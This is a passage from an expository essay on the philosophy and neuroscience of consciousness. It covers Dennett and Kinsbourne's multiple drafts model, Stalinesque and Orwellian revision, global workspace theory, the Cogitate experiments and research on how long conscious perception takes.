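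In the version Scotti describes, each spot is on for 150 milliseconds, with 50 milliseconds of darkness between them. Dennett makes the first spot red and the second green, so the green light appears 200 milliseconds after the red one. If the spot seems to travel during the dark interval, it seems to turn green at about 175 milliseconds, before the green light has appeared. Nothing about the red flash indicates which colour will come next, or whether there will be a second flash.

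Without precognition, the brain can't produce the change of colour until it has registered the green spot. Yet people report that the spot changed colour *before* it reached its final position. If they were already conscious of the green spot in that position, it seems too late for the brain to add an experience of the spot moving towards it.

### Stalinesque and Orwellian revision

A believer in the theatre can explain the false report in two ways. The brain may change the content before it becomes conscious, so that the experience itself is false. Dennett calls this a Stalinesque revision, after Stalin's show trials, which presented invented events to a real audience. Or the experience may be accurate, but the brain then changes the memory of it. Dennett calls this an Orwellian revision, after George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which officials rewrite old newspapers.

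Over long periods these are plainly different. Suppose a red bus passed the woman on Monday, and on Tuesday she remembers it as green. Either her memory has changed, or she misperceived its colour on Monday. If she told her friend on Monday evening that the bus was red, her memory has changed.

With the coloured spots, the whole revision is over before anyone can ask her about it:

| Time after red spot appears | On the screen | Stalinesque account | Orwellian account |
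|---|---|---|---|
| 0–150 ms | Red spot | Her brain registers red, but she isn't conscious of it yet | She sees a still red spot |
| 150–200 ms | Nothing | She still has no experience of the spot | She sees no movement |
| 200–350 ms | Green spot | Her brain registers green and produces a journey with a change of colour | She sees a still green spot |
| Shortly afterwards | Nothing | She sees a red spot move and turn green | A memory of a moving spot replaces her memory of two still ones |
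| When asked | Nothing | "It moved and turned green" | "It moved and turned green" |

(The times in the table ignore the delay before signals from the eyes reach the rest of the brain.)

The Stalinesque account seems open to a simple test. It implies that she isn't conscious of the red spot until at least 200 milliseconds after it appears, because her brain has to wait for the green one. We could ask her to press a button as soon as she experiences red. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect her to press it just as quickly whether or not a green spot follows. They also point out that people's deliberate responses are nearly as fast as their nerves and muscles allow, which leaves no time for a 200-millisecond wait. So she would start to press before her brain registered the green spot.

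This seems to support the Orwellian account, but a defender of the Stalinesque one can reply that the woman began to press *unconsciously*, just as a driver may move her foot towards the brake before she is aware of the child in the road. The woman formed the intention to press when she saw red, and unconscious processes then carried it out. The Orwellian can object that she was told to wait until she experienced red, and that she insists she did. But she insists on this only later, by which time her experience of the red spot could have been misdated to before the press.

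The Orwellian account is just as hard to refute. On this account, the subject saw two motionless spots and then forgot them, so we would expect her to deny ever seeing them.

Dennett argues that a perfect brain scanner wouldn't settle the dispute either. Both sides can agree about when and where the brain registers red and green, produces the false journey and begins the button press. They disagree only about whether the false content enters before or after the experience. To settle this, the scanner would need to detect consciousness, and researchers would have to find the signature of consciousness by comparing brain activity with what people report. On both accounts, those reports would come after the revision. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference between the two accounts is only verbal.

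### A missing disc and a hopping rabbit

The same pair of explanations fits an effect called metacontrast. An experimenter flashes a disc for about 30 milliseconds, then a ring that closely surrounds the spot where the disc was. People report seeing only the ring, but when asked to guess whether there were one or two stimuli, they do much better than chance. On the Stalinesque account, they were never conscious of the disc, but it influenced their guesses unconsciously. On the Orwellian account, they consciously saw the disc, but the ring then wiped out nearly all memory of it, leaving just enough to improve their guesses.

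Here the two accounts agree that people saw the ring but disagree about whether they also had a separate experience of the disc. This makes it harder to accept that the difference is only verbal. If the ring had come ten seconds later, everyone would think there was a fact about whether people had seen the disc.

The "cutaneous rabbit", a touch illusion that Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick reported in 1972, is harder for the Stalinesque account to explain. Mechanical tappers deliver perhaps five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm. People feel a series of evenly spaced taps, as if a small animal were hopping up the arm, and the second tap already seems to land beyond the wrist. If the experimenter leaves out the later taps, people feel all five at the wrist.

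So the second tap's apparent location depends on the sixth, the first one near the elbow. The taps come 50 to 200 milliseconds apart, so the sixth comes 200 to 800 milliseconds after the second. A Stalinesque brain would have to hold back the second tap that long, or delay it only when more taps were coming, but it has no advance information about that. Dennett and Kinsbourne raise this as a puzzle for anyone who thinks experiences are edited before they reach the theatre. An Orwellian account avoids the long delay, but it implies that people who sincerely describe a hop they felt a moment ago never felt it.

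### Multiple drafts

Dennett and Kinsbourne replace the theatre with what they call the multiple drafts model. On this model, many processes across the brain interpret what the senses deliver, over hundreds of milliseconds, and revise one another's results. They summarise their disagreement with the theatre in three theses:

1. When a part of the brain has detected a feature, it doesn't have to present that feature to a more central observer who detects it again.
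2. Brain events happen at definite times, but these times don't determine when things seem to happen.
3. The stream of consciousness isn't a single story. Several partly conflicting versions exist at once and keep changing, and none of them is the true version.

On this model the brain only has to conclude that one spot moved and changed colour. It doesn't have to draw the spot at each point of its journey, because there is no inner observer to see the drawing. This removes the puzzle of how the brain could insert the journey in time. It also fits the letters, since the brain reaches its conclusion after both flashes, although the conclusion is about what happened between them.

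People's reports depend partly on when someone asks. An early question may elicit a draft that later processes would have revised, and it also disturbs the process. If the woman's friend waits until the next day, the woman may have no story to tell, or one that she has tidied up to make sense.

But most people feel that they have one stream of thought. In the *Précis*, Dennett attributes this to a "virtual machine", a computing term for a machine that exists as software on hardware of a different design. Specialist circuits in the brain work in parallel, and shifting coalitions of them produce something like a series of thoughts. Most drafts soon disappear, but some "get promoted to further functional roles". Promotion sounds a little like crossing a boundary into consciousness, so Dennett has to say that it can take many forms and that no single form makes a content conscious. As Scotti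 explains, he later compared consciousness to fame or political influence in the brain. People can become famous without going anywhere, and there need not be an exact instant when it happens.

Several commentators on the 1992 paper asked whether each of the small judgments scattered around the brain is conscious. In their reply, *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, Dennett and Kinsbourne consider three answers. If none of the judgments is conscious, consciousness must come at some later stage, which brings back the theatre. If all of them are, it is hard to see why experience isn't a jumble, or why a person isn't several people. If only some are, something must distinguish them from the rest. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that the judgments become part of a person's experience by affecting one another and the person's behaviour, which takes time. They think no further event makes the judgments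 conscious, so any exact moment we chose as the start of consciousness would be arbitrary.

### From "no test" to "no fact"

The weakest step in the argument comes after the button press. Even if no test could distinguish a Stalinesque revision from an Orwellian one, one of them might still have happened. The number of raindrops that fell on the street in the last minute was either odd or even, although nobody will ever find out which. Verificationism is the view that a claim is neither true nor false unless someone could in principle verify it, and few philosophers now accept it as a general rule. According to Scotti, Seager calls Dennett's version "micro-verificationism" because it applies only to periods of a few hundred milliseconds. The smaller scope makes the view less drastic, but doesn't explain why it should be true of such short periods.

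Richard Rorty willingly took the step in his review of the book for the London Review of Books. He thought that once people stop believing in an inner subject, they will lose interest in what was present to it at a given instant. He also saw that opponents such as Thomas Nagel and John Searle would insist on "brute facts" about immediate experience, and that no direct argument would settle the matter. Dennett ends the book by saying he has replaced one family of metaphors with another.

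Dennett treats experience differently from raindrops because an experience is how things seem to someone. If the woman was conscious of a still green spot for a tenth of a second and no trace of it ever reached her memory, her speech or her other behaviour, there was a way things seemed to her that she could never discover. Dennett mocks this idea in the book as the "objectively subjective". He denies that someone can be conscious of a stimulus without believing that she is.

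This brings Dennett surprisingly close to the theatre picture, which also suggests that experience is self-intimating. Without that assumption or one like it, he can't rule out an experience that leaves no trace. His opponents can say that people sometimes fail to notice features of their experience, as the shape of the visual field suggests. But that example doesn't prove them right about the green spot, because people can examine their visual field for as long as they like but can't go back to a tenth of a second they have forgotten.

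In 1996, the philosopher Kathleen Akins tried to reach Dennett's conclusion with an argument that relies less on what people can test. Her reconstruction, as Scotti reports it, starts from an assumption that the Stalinesque and Orwellian accounts share, that the brain works like a production line. On both accounts, the brain registers two spots, infers that one spot moved, and then produces an experience or a memory to match. We can ask whether a product became conscious before or after a particular stage only if the brain works this way.

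Dennett's conclusion depends on two further premises. The first is that an experience and the brain activity underlying it have to match only in content. The brain must represent a spot that turned green halfway, but no brain event has to occur at a corresponding halfway point. The second is that the brain has no separate stage that turns its interpretation of a scene into an experience. Different groups of cells handle shape, colour, position and movement at the same time and influence one another, and together they produce an interpretation that guides what the woman does and says. If both premises are true, the question of whether the revision came before or after the experience has no answer, because there was no separate event in which the interpretation became an experience.

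Dennett himself compares the mind to the British Empire. Even if we knew the exact day each official heard about the treaty, there might be no exact day on which *the Empire* heard. The Empire's knowledge consisted of what its officials knew and did, and they didn't all learn of the treaty at once.

This version is better than the argument from untestability because it explains why the fact is missing. But it depends heavily on the premise about the brain, which could be false. Scotti mentions work on the macaque visual system as support, and there is good evidence that vision involves many areas working in parallel, with connections in both directions. This isn't enough to establish the premise, since parallel processes can still lead to a common threshold, just as an empire can have a capital. If the law had said that the Empire knew whatever the King knew, the Empire would have learned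 the news on the day a messenger reached London. Teed Rockwell, in *Awareness, mental phenomena, and consciousness* (1996), likewise doubts that the multiple drafts model by itself eliminates the distinction between the two revisions, though he thinks an analysis of mental phenomena can.

Cartesian materialists can therefore give up the inner observer and the single meeting point in the brain, and still look for something there that plays the part of the capital. Ned Block, Michael Lockwood, and Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie all replied to Dennett by defending some version of the boundary or the timing facts he denied.

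## Defences of a central stage without an observer

The best-known candidate for a central stage in the brain is the global workspace, which the psychologist Bernard Baars described in 1988. Baars kept the image of a theatre but removed the conscious spectator.

### An audience in the dark

Baars thought of the brain as a collection of specialised processes that work unconsciously. One recognises faces, another assembles sentences, and another steers the hand. He proposed that they share a small working memory, the global workspace, and that the brain broadcasts whatever is in it to all of them. On his account, information is conscious while it is in the workspace.

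In Baars's version of the theatre, attention is a spotlight, and whatever it lights up on the stage is conscious. The audience in the dark is made up of unconscious specialists. This reverses the everyday picture, in which a spectator has to see the stage before anything is conscious. When the woman at the window hears her bus, a speech specialist can use the information to form the words "that's mine", a memory specialist can store it, and a movement specialist can start her towards the door. The woman experiences the bus because so many of her specialists have the information, although none of them experiences it. Each specialist can do much less than she can, so there is no regress.

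Dehaene and Naccache (2001) turned this into a hypothesis about neurons. At any moment, separate networks in the woman's brain are unconsciously processing the sound of the bus, the hum of a fridge and the pressure of her shoes. If attention strengthens the activity that represents the bus, neurons with long-distance connections spread it to other areas, which send signals back and keep it going. Workspace theorists call this sudden spread "ignition". The competing activity soon dies away. Once the activity representing the bus has lasted long enough, the systems for recognising, remembering, evaluating and acting can all use it, and she can report that she hears a bus. Dehaene and Naccache propose that this wide availability *is* what we experience as a conscious state. They give the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a major role in this process.

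A 1994 experiment by Debner and Jacoby illustrates what availability adds. They flashed a word, masked it, and then showed people the beginning of a word to complete with any ending that didn't produce the flashed word. People managed this when they were aware of the flashed word, but when the flash was too brief for awareness, they tended to produce the word they were supposed to avoid. The word had evidently influenced whatever process finds endings, but people couldn't apply the instruction to it. We would expect this result if unconscious information reaches only a few specialists, but it doesn't show that the other specialists all receive their information from a single workspace.

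### Fame in the brain

Dennett mostly welcomed the workspace model, despite its resemblance to the Cartesian theatre he had criticised. In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (2000), he agrees that a consensus is forming around the model and offers "friendly amendments". His main amendment compares consciousness to fame rather than television. An event must be converted into a special signal to appear on television, but a novelist can become famous without leaving her house. Similarly, the activity that represents the colour of the bus can stay in the part of the brain that analyses colour while its influence spreads.

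Taken literally, the fame metaphor would bring back the regress, since people are famous only if other conscious people know about them. Dennett therefore replaces fame with the weaker notion of "clout", or political influence. The content with the most clout dominates control of the body until another displaces it, and no central authority assigns that influence.

Dennett then tells a story about Jim, who has written a remarkable first novel. *Time* has prepared a cover story on him and Oprah Winfrey has booked him for her show, but an earthquake destroys San Francisco and nobody thinks about anything else for a month. Jim had everything that normally makes a person famous, but he didn't become famous. Fame consists in what happens afterwards, so he had no hidden fame that the public failed to notice. Dennett says that, in the same way, a content that has none of the usual effects on memory,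 speech and action was never conscious, even if it came close to being so.

The story explains Dennett's view well but gives little independent support for it. Everyone agrees that fame depends on other people's reactions. It's much less obvious that a stab of pain hurts only if it goes on to affect something else, and anyone who doubts this will think pain differs from fame in this respect.

### Where the workspace and fame still differ

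In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, Dennett and Kinsbourne disagree with Baars only about his assumption, in a commentary written with Fehling, that the workspace must be a *system*, with every item either inside or outside it. They would rather say that the brain can perform only a limited number of certain feats at once, and that performing them amounts to having something like a workspace. In a later footnote, Dennett says that the workspace is not a Cartesian theatre, because no threshold fixes when a content enters consciousness, and the competing drafts count as conscious only in retrospect.

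Dennett and Kinsbourne (1994), in *Counting Consciousnesses*, compare contents in the brain to three horses galloping round a track. Each horse leads for a while, and eventually they all slow to a walk. We can say exactly when each horse was in front, but none of them won, because there was no finish line. Similarly, scientists could perhaps say exactly when each content dominated the brain. But on their view, a content doesn't become conscious by dominating the brain, and it can be conscious without ever doing so.

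Ignition looks more like a finish line. Dennett accepts that the competition among contents has "important bifurcations or thresholds", after which things can go very differently. In 1992 he and Kinsbourne demanded that anyone who picks a brain property as the mark of consciousness justify the choice. Workspace theorists have a good reason to choose ignition, because it makes a content widely available, and Dennett agrees that consciousness consists in wide availability.

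The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether information reaches different brain systems at about the same time. If ignition makes the sound of the bus available to speech, memory and movement almost together, the brain has something like a central stage, and Dennett's position becomes hard to distinguish from Baars's. If those systems receive the sound at noticeably different times, any choice of the moment when it became conscious is arbitrary.

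### Whether anyone believes in the theatre

Many philosophers, including Block, Shoemaker and Michael Tye, complained that Dennett was attacking a view nobody held. Neuroscientists already knew of no single seat of consciousness in the brain. Damasio sided with Dennett and Kinsbourne, writing in his commentary on their paper that the idea they were attacking "informs virtually all research on mind and brain, explicitly or implicitly".

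O'Brien and Opie's *A Defence of Cartesian Materialism* (1999) reproduces an exchange between Tye and Dennett. Tye had said that someone can believe in felt experience, as something more than judgment, without believing that it all happens in one place. Dennett replied that such a person must still distinguish the brain activity that is felt from the activity that isn't. He argued that this requires a privileged medium in the brain, and that information becomes conscious when the brain converts it into that medium. He allowed that the medium "might be anatomically spread around".

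This makes the view being criticised more realistic, since many people who believe in felt experience probably think that something in the brain separates it from unconscious processing. But the lack of a single meeting point in the brain no longer counts against that view.

In a blog discussion, *There is no place in the brain where it all comes together?*, Eric Thomson calls his own rough view of consciousness "probably a version of Cartesian Materialism". He notes that several brain areas receive signals from many senses, and reports that Dennett's claim, as Dennett agreed in correspondence, was about function and not anatomy. Another contributor, Arnold Trehub, defends an actual stage, a system of neurons that represents the space around a person. In Trehub's model, the self is the point from which that space is laid out, and unconscious mechanisms outside the stage detect what is on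 it.

In *Consciousness Explained: Ignoring Ryle and Co.*, a review of Dennett's book, Sedivy (1995) objects instead that by the 1990s his most important opponents were philosophers who hold that we understand people and brains in two different ways, neither of which reduces to the other, rather than dualists or Cartesian materialists. For these philosophers, facts about the timing of brain events aren't enough to correct the woman's account of what she experienced. Sedivy had counted Dennett among them because of his earlier work.

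### O'Brien and Opie's spread-out stage

O'Brien and Opie defend Cartesian materialism under the revised description. They reply that Dennett's argument about the perfect brain scanner assumes what they call the dissociation thesis, which is that the brain can explicitly represent something without the person being conscious of it.

If that thesis is false, and a content becomes conscious simply because the brain explicitly represents it, a perfect scanner could settle the case of the red spot that seems to turn green. If the visual cortex represents a still red spot, then a still green one, and only then a moving spot that changes colour, the woman saw two still spots and her brain later revised her memory. If the cortex never represents a still green spot, the revision came before the experience.

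They argue that whether anyone can reject the dissociation thesis depends on how the brain computes. According to the classical theory, thinking consists in manipulating symbols, as a digital computer does. The woman's decision to wait for the rain to stop relies on many beliefs that she isn't conscious of at the time, such as that rain soaks coats. On the classical theory, these beliefs can affect her decision only if her brain contains symbols for them, so it must contain many unconscious symbols.

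A classical theorist might suggest that only one special type of symbol structure is conscious. O'Brien and Opie answer that types such as lists and arrays differ in how a program uses them, not in their physical make-up. Singling out one type would therefore tie consciousness to a kind of processing, whereas a Cartesian materialist needs to tie it to a medium.

Connectionists instead model the brain as a network of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Such a network can store what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and that knowledge affects its behaviour without any current pattern of activity standing for it. The belief about coats could then influence the woman without being explicitly represented. O'Brien and Opie can therefore hold that everything the brain explicitly represents is conscious.

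O'Brien and Opie have found a gap in Dennett's argument, but filling it raises problems. In Debner and Jacoby's experiment, a word that people were unaware of still affected their answers, so their brains seem to have represented it. O'Brien and Opie would have to say either that the word had its effect without being explicitly represented, or that people did experience it and couldn't report it. The second answer relies on the sort of unnoticed experience that Dennett rejects. Spreading the stage across the brain also brings back the question, from the debate over the 1992 paper, of why experience isn't a jumble if scattered representations are each conscious.

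### Felt experience

Block thought that Dennett and Kinsbourne had assumed their conclusion. They treat how things seem to a person as a matter of what she judges, and Block objected that phenomenal consciousness, if it exists, isn't just a matter of judgments. He suggested that the brain might have a "Cartesian Module". Several parts of the brain might represent the same flash, but only the one in this module would be felt.

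Dennett and Kinsbourne asked in reply how anyone could find the module. If researchers ask people what they experienced, both the Stalinesque and the Orwellian accounts can explain the reports. Watching your own brain on a perfect scanner wouldn't help, because you would still have to judge what you were experiencing, and Block had said that judgments don't exhaust experience. The reply shows that Block has no way to locate the module, but it rules out the module only if we already accept that experience can't go beyond what a person could ever judge about it.

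Dennett later used Jim against Block too. Block had argued for experiences that people don't know they are having, and Dennett asked what makes them experiences. He thinks it is enough to distinguish contents that achieve fame in the brain from those that could have but didn't. Block denied that there was any consensus on the workspace. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), he argues that researchers who seem to agree are using "consciousness" for different things.

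The British philosopher Michael Lockwood argued that Dennett's evidence does not require us to give up Cartesian materialism. He also objected that Dennett does not adequately account for qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red, and so makes no progress on the traditional mind–body problem.

Dennett generally answers appeals to qualia by distinguishing two meanings of the word. It may refer to the small effects of an experience, which are too numerous for any theory to list in full, such as the alarm one shade of yellow causes in someone once hit by a yellow car. Such qualia exist, but a workspace theory can accommodate them. The word may instead refer to something in the experience independent of all its causes and effects. Dennett compares this to a naive American's belief that dollars, unlike francs or yen, have a value of their own apart from what they buy. No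 economist could explain that extra value, but nobody has a reason to believe in it. Lockwood's side can answer that the comparison fails because people seem to be directly acquainted with the look of red, and nobody is acquainted with the intrinsic value of a dollar. Dennett treats this conviction as something for science to explain, without assuming that it is true.

Dennett and Kinsbourne also deny that they have abolished consciousness. They want to keep the word and change its definition, as most biologists did with "gene" after finding that genes weren't quite what Mendel had described.

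Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, suggest a compromise between Dennett and Block. They treat felt quality and access as conditions that every conscious state must meet. They side with Dennett in holding that a content with the right structure to be felt is still unconscious if it can't influence anything else in the system, and with Block in holding that availability alone isn't enough. They add that "access" needn't imply someone who does the accessing, because it can mean that information in some of the brain's subsystems is available to others. Their proposal would rule out Block's unnoticed experiences by definition, so he has little reason to accept it without further evidence.

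### The Cogitate experiments

Workspace theory makes claims about the brain that experiments can test. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that supporters of two rival theories helped to design. Dehaene represented workspace theory. Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness is a network's power to influence itself. Tononi and his colleagues think this network lies mainly at the back of the cortex. According to ARC-COGITATE's own history of the project, which has the same title, the work took seven years. Both sides agreed in advance what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

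The study had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and recorded 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks fast changes in brain activity from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. In each block, they watched for two particular targets. When the targets were a face and an object, for example, the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task. This helped the researchers separate seeing a picture from doing something with it.

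| | What IIT's supporters predicted | Result | What workspace supporters predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | Best at the back; the front adds nothing | Confirmed | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Category, yes; identity, no; orientation, only a faint and doubtful MEG signal |
| What happens while the picture stays on | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Confirmed for category, but not for orientation | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it goes | A burst only when it appears |
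| Which areas synchronise | Lasting synchrony within the back | Not found | Brief synchrony between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex | Not found with the planned measure; found with another |

The missing second burst is the most serious result for the workspace. When a blank screen replaces a face, the viewer's experience plainly changes, so the workspace should have registered it. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although 123 responded when pictures appeared. An exploratory analysis found one electrode with two bursts, but both came earlier than predicted. Weak equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the same methods found responses in visual areas when the picture disappeared.

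IIT's main failure was the lack of lasting synchrony. This evidence is less secure, because one of the main analyses needed electrodes in early visual areas and only 12 were there, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT's prediction about duration did better, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown.

These results bear only indirectly on the inner theatre. Ferrante and colleagues tested where each theory's supporters place consciousness in the brain, not whether it consists in broadcasting or in integrated information. A workspace theorist could therefore place the workspace elsewhere in the brain and keep the theory. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) calls this limitation a pity, but a necessary one when comparing two such different theories. The participants also saw every picture clearly, so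 the study couldn't show what distinguishes conscious from unconscious content.

Both theories draw a boundary between conscious and unconscious contents without positing an inner observer. For Dehaene, a content is conscious if the brain broadcasts it; for Tononi, if it belongs to the network with the most integrated information. A clear result in favour of either theory would therefore have left Dennett's opponents with a boundary to defend, but it wouldn't have shown that an experience happens at the exact moment a content crosses that boundary.

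The result on face orientation bears most directly on the dispute about a stage. Participants could see which way a face was turned, and the researchers could read this from electrodes at the back of the brain with about 95% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. They found no sign of it in the prefrontal recordings. This counts against a prefrontal stage on which the whole scene appears, and it fits Dennett's claim that contents can become conscious without leaving the areas that analyse them. The result isn't decisive, because the workspace is also supposed to include parietal and higher sensory areas, which the researchers set aside to focus on where the two theories differ most.

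The team also had no recordings from single neurons. Ferrante and colleagues expect animal studies to help with this. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in non-human primates and mice. Animals can't say what they saw, but Dennett accepts that a monkey's trained responses can stand in for a report.

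## Whether an experience begins at an exact moment

Dennett's argument is strongest over very short intervals. When a red spot seems to turn green, the Stalinesque account (a false experience) and the Orwellian account (a false memory) differ over what happens in roughly 200 milliseconds. Psychologists have since found that an event more than 400 milliseconds after a stimulus appears can change what people report about it. The longer interval gives experimenters more time to work with, and it also makes both accounts harder to accept, because either experience lags almost half a second behind the world or people can completely forget something they saw less than half a second ago.

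### Two offsets in one stream

The longest of these delays comes from an experiment using *sequential metacontrast*. In this method, a vernier (two short vertical bars, one above the other, with the lower bar shifted slightly to the left or right) appears in the middle of a screen for about 20 milliseconds. Pairs of straight lines follow, each pair further from the centre, so people see two streams of lines moving apart. They attend to one stream and say which way its lines are offset.

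Observers don't see the central line, because the lines beside it mask it, much as a ring can hide a disc. Yet its offset seems to travel along the stream, and the straight lines all look shifted. Guessing helps observers with the disc, but according to *Invisibility and interpretation*, they can't tell even by guessing whether there was a vernier (a line with such an offset) in the centre.

The experimenter can also shift one of the later lines in the opposite direction. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, found that the two offsets then merge and people can't report them separately. The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig give the details in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*. Participants judged a single offset correctly about 75% of the time, but adding an opposite offset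 reduced this to 50%, no better than guessing. The offsets merged for all observers when they were 290 milliseconds apart, and for half of the observers at 450 milliseconds. They merged even when the researchers told participants where the offsets were and asked them to report each one.

Closeness in time alone does not determine which offsets merge. *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted* (Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog, 2024) describes a version of the experiment with offsets at 0, 290 and 450 milliseconds. The first two merge, but people can report the third separately, even though it comes only 160 milliseconds after the second. Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne, which ran these experiments, concludes that a window of unconscious processing opens when the stream starts and closes some time later.

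The end of a window looks rather like a finish line, but merging is an imperfect guide to where a window ends. Vogelsang and colleagues also found that a gap in the stream stopped offsets from merging without ending the window, so two offsets can fall within one window and stay separate.

The effect also occurs without moving streams. If two verniers with opposite offsets appear briefly in the same place, one right after the other, people report a single line with an intermediate offset. In an experiment that Michel and Doerig describe, researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex at different times after the first vernier. Early pulses made the second offset dominate people's reports, and later ones favoured the first. Pulses still had an effect after 370 milliseconds, so the brain must have kept some separate information about the two verniers until then.

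### Cues that come after the stimulus

*Retro-cueing* experiments keep the stimulus the same and change what people attend to afterwards. Claire Sergent and her colleagues showed people a barely visible pattern, then drew their attention to where it had been. A cue as late as 400 milliseconds afterwards made people better at judging the pattern and more likely to say they had seen it.

Sergent thinks the cue made an unconscious trace conscious. Ian Phillips, who also disputes Dennett and Kinsbourne's account of timing, prefers the explanation that people had already seen the pattern and the cue preserved what remained of their fading memory of it. The cue reduced how often people guessed but didn't make their other answers more precise. This seemed to favour Sergent, because it suggested that the cue had switched the pattern from unseen to seen. Phillips objects that the statistical model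 behind this finding rests on mistaken assumptions about visual memory.

Michel and Doerig suggest asking people whether they saw the pattern before or after the cue. If the cue triggers a new perception of the pattern, they argue, the pattern should seem to come with the cue or after it. If the pattern seems to come first, the cue must have affected the experience of an earlier event. They knew of no data on this. Even with data, people's answers might not tell us when the experience occurred, because the brain could represent the pattern as earlier even if people became conscious of the pattern and the cue at the same time.

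More recent experiments suggest that a late cue can bring back part of a stimulus without the rest. *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace* (preLights, 2026) describes how researchers flashed a word for 12 to 48 milliseconds among visual masks. About 200 milliseconds after the word disappeared, participants heard a cue that was related or unrelated in meaning. A related cue helped them detect and identify the word, but not judge whether it was in capitals. Cues played before the word also improved judgments about capitals.

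The late cue gave people access to the word but apparently not to its appearance. This is hard to explain if the cue simply brings a stored image onto a stage. An Orwellian could say that people briefly saw the letters and then forgot their shapes, while a defender of unconscious processing could say that only the meaning became conscious. In Dennett's model, different systems can use different information about the word at different times, without a complete image of it.

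### Fleming and Michel's 350 milliseconds

Michel and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming use effects of this kind to estimate the minimum time that conscious perception takes. They argue that a later event can't change how a stimulus looks once someone is conscious of it, so conscious perception of the stimulus must take at least as long as the longest delay at which an event still changes its appearance.

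Masking experiments put the minimum delay between a stimulus and conscious perception of it at about 70 milliseconds. Stronger evidence of a delay comes from an experiment with two segments of a straight line, which look misaligned when a rectangle appears between them, even if it appears 200 milliseconds after the segments. Experiments using sequential metacontrast, magnetic pulses and retro-cues raise the minimum to between 350 and 450 milliseconds. Fleming and Michel conclude that conscious perception doesn't generally occur within 350 milliseconds of a stimulus.

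Fleming and Michel accept that people often react much faster. Participants can move their eyes towards a face after only 100 milliseconds, for example. But Fleming and Michel think that unconscious vision guides such reactions, and that conscious vision is more useful for planning. A fast baseball pitch reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds, so on their view the batter may only be starting to consciously see the ball leave the pitcher's hand when it is almost time to hit it.

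But the batter seems to see the ball arrive as he swings. Fleming and Michel answer with Dennett and Kinsbourne's distinction between when an experience occurs and when it represents events as occurring. A late experience can represent the ball and the swing as simultaneous, so there is no gap for the batter to notice. Fleming and Michel use this part of Dennett's argument to defend a Stalinesque account, and they accept the long delay that he and Kinsbourne saw as a problem for it.

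The experiments do not provide enough support for the word "generally". Fleming and Michel allow that 450 milliseconds may be an extreme case and that consciousness may sometimes be faster. In *Too slow to see*, Arstila and Railo argue that Fleming and Michel rely on rare effects, and that conscious perception can emerge after around 200 milliseconds and guide behaviour. The delay may be shorter for an ordinary object, such as a bus, than for a stream of moving lines.

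Michel and Doerig's partial answer is that the brain has no advance information about what will follow, as with the taps in the rabbit illusion. So if it waits in trials with two offsets, it must also wait in otherwise identical trials with one. This makes it harder to argue that the delay occurs only when there is a conflict to resolve. But it doesn't show that the brain waits equally long for other kinds of stimulus, because the moving stream might itself require more time.

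### Early experience, later revision

Phillips thinks the inference fails even for the moving lines. The inference depends on two assumptions that he rejects. The first is that conscious perception of a target has a single speed, at least when attention and context stay the same. The second, which he calls a Cartesian "finish line", is that signals reach consciousness at one definite moment. Blackmore, in *Conscious vision and the perils of Cartesian materialism*, also rejects the idea that consciousness happens at a particular moment. De Jong, in *Conscious vision*, objects that Fleming and Michel's interpretation makes consciousness too discrete and serial.

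On Phillips's alternative, people become conscious of a stimulus quickly, but their first experience of it is partial and unsettled, and later information adds to it or revises it. The woman at the window might first be aware of something large and moving, then of a bus and its number. If something changes how the number looks to her after 350 milliseconds, she may still have seen something before then.

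Experiments by Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin lend this some support. Participants had to distinguish a target followed by a mask from one mask followed by another, and they did much better when they had to respond quickly than when they responded slowly. Information about the target was evidently available briefly and then lost, so a slow report can underestimate what people could have reported earlier. Dennett and Kinsbourne could describe the fast response as an early probe of a draft that the brain later revises.

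Fleming and Michel can reply that unconscious perception guided the fast responses. Phillips objects that they cannot simply assume this, because researchers still dispute many supposed cases of unconscious action, including those in blindsight. The two sides again face the problem of the button press. They have better data about what people can do, but they still have no agreed way to tell whether people do it consciously.

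*Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration* (Vogelsang, Menétrey and colleagues, 2024) raises a further difficulty for the idea that nothing is conscious until the merging is over. It starts from the observation that people who group the moving lines differently also merge the offsets differently. If the grouping influences the merging, perception may be part of the process as well as its result. This would fit Phillips's account, but only if people are conscious of the grouping while the merging is still under way.

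### Pressing at the midpoint

Cowan and Greenspahn (1995) used reaction times to study how people see one spot move between two places. On half the trials, a spot appeared on the left and then, 100 milliseconds later, on the right, which looked like continuous movement. On the other half, it appeared on the left twice, so people couldn't know in advance whether it would seem to move. In one condition, people responded when the spot seemed to pass the midpoint, and in the other, when it reached the end.

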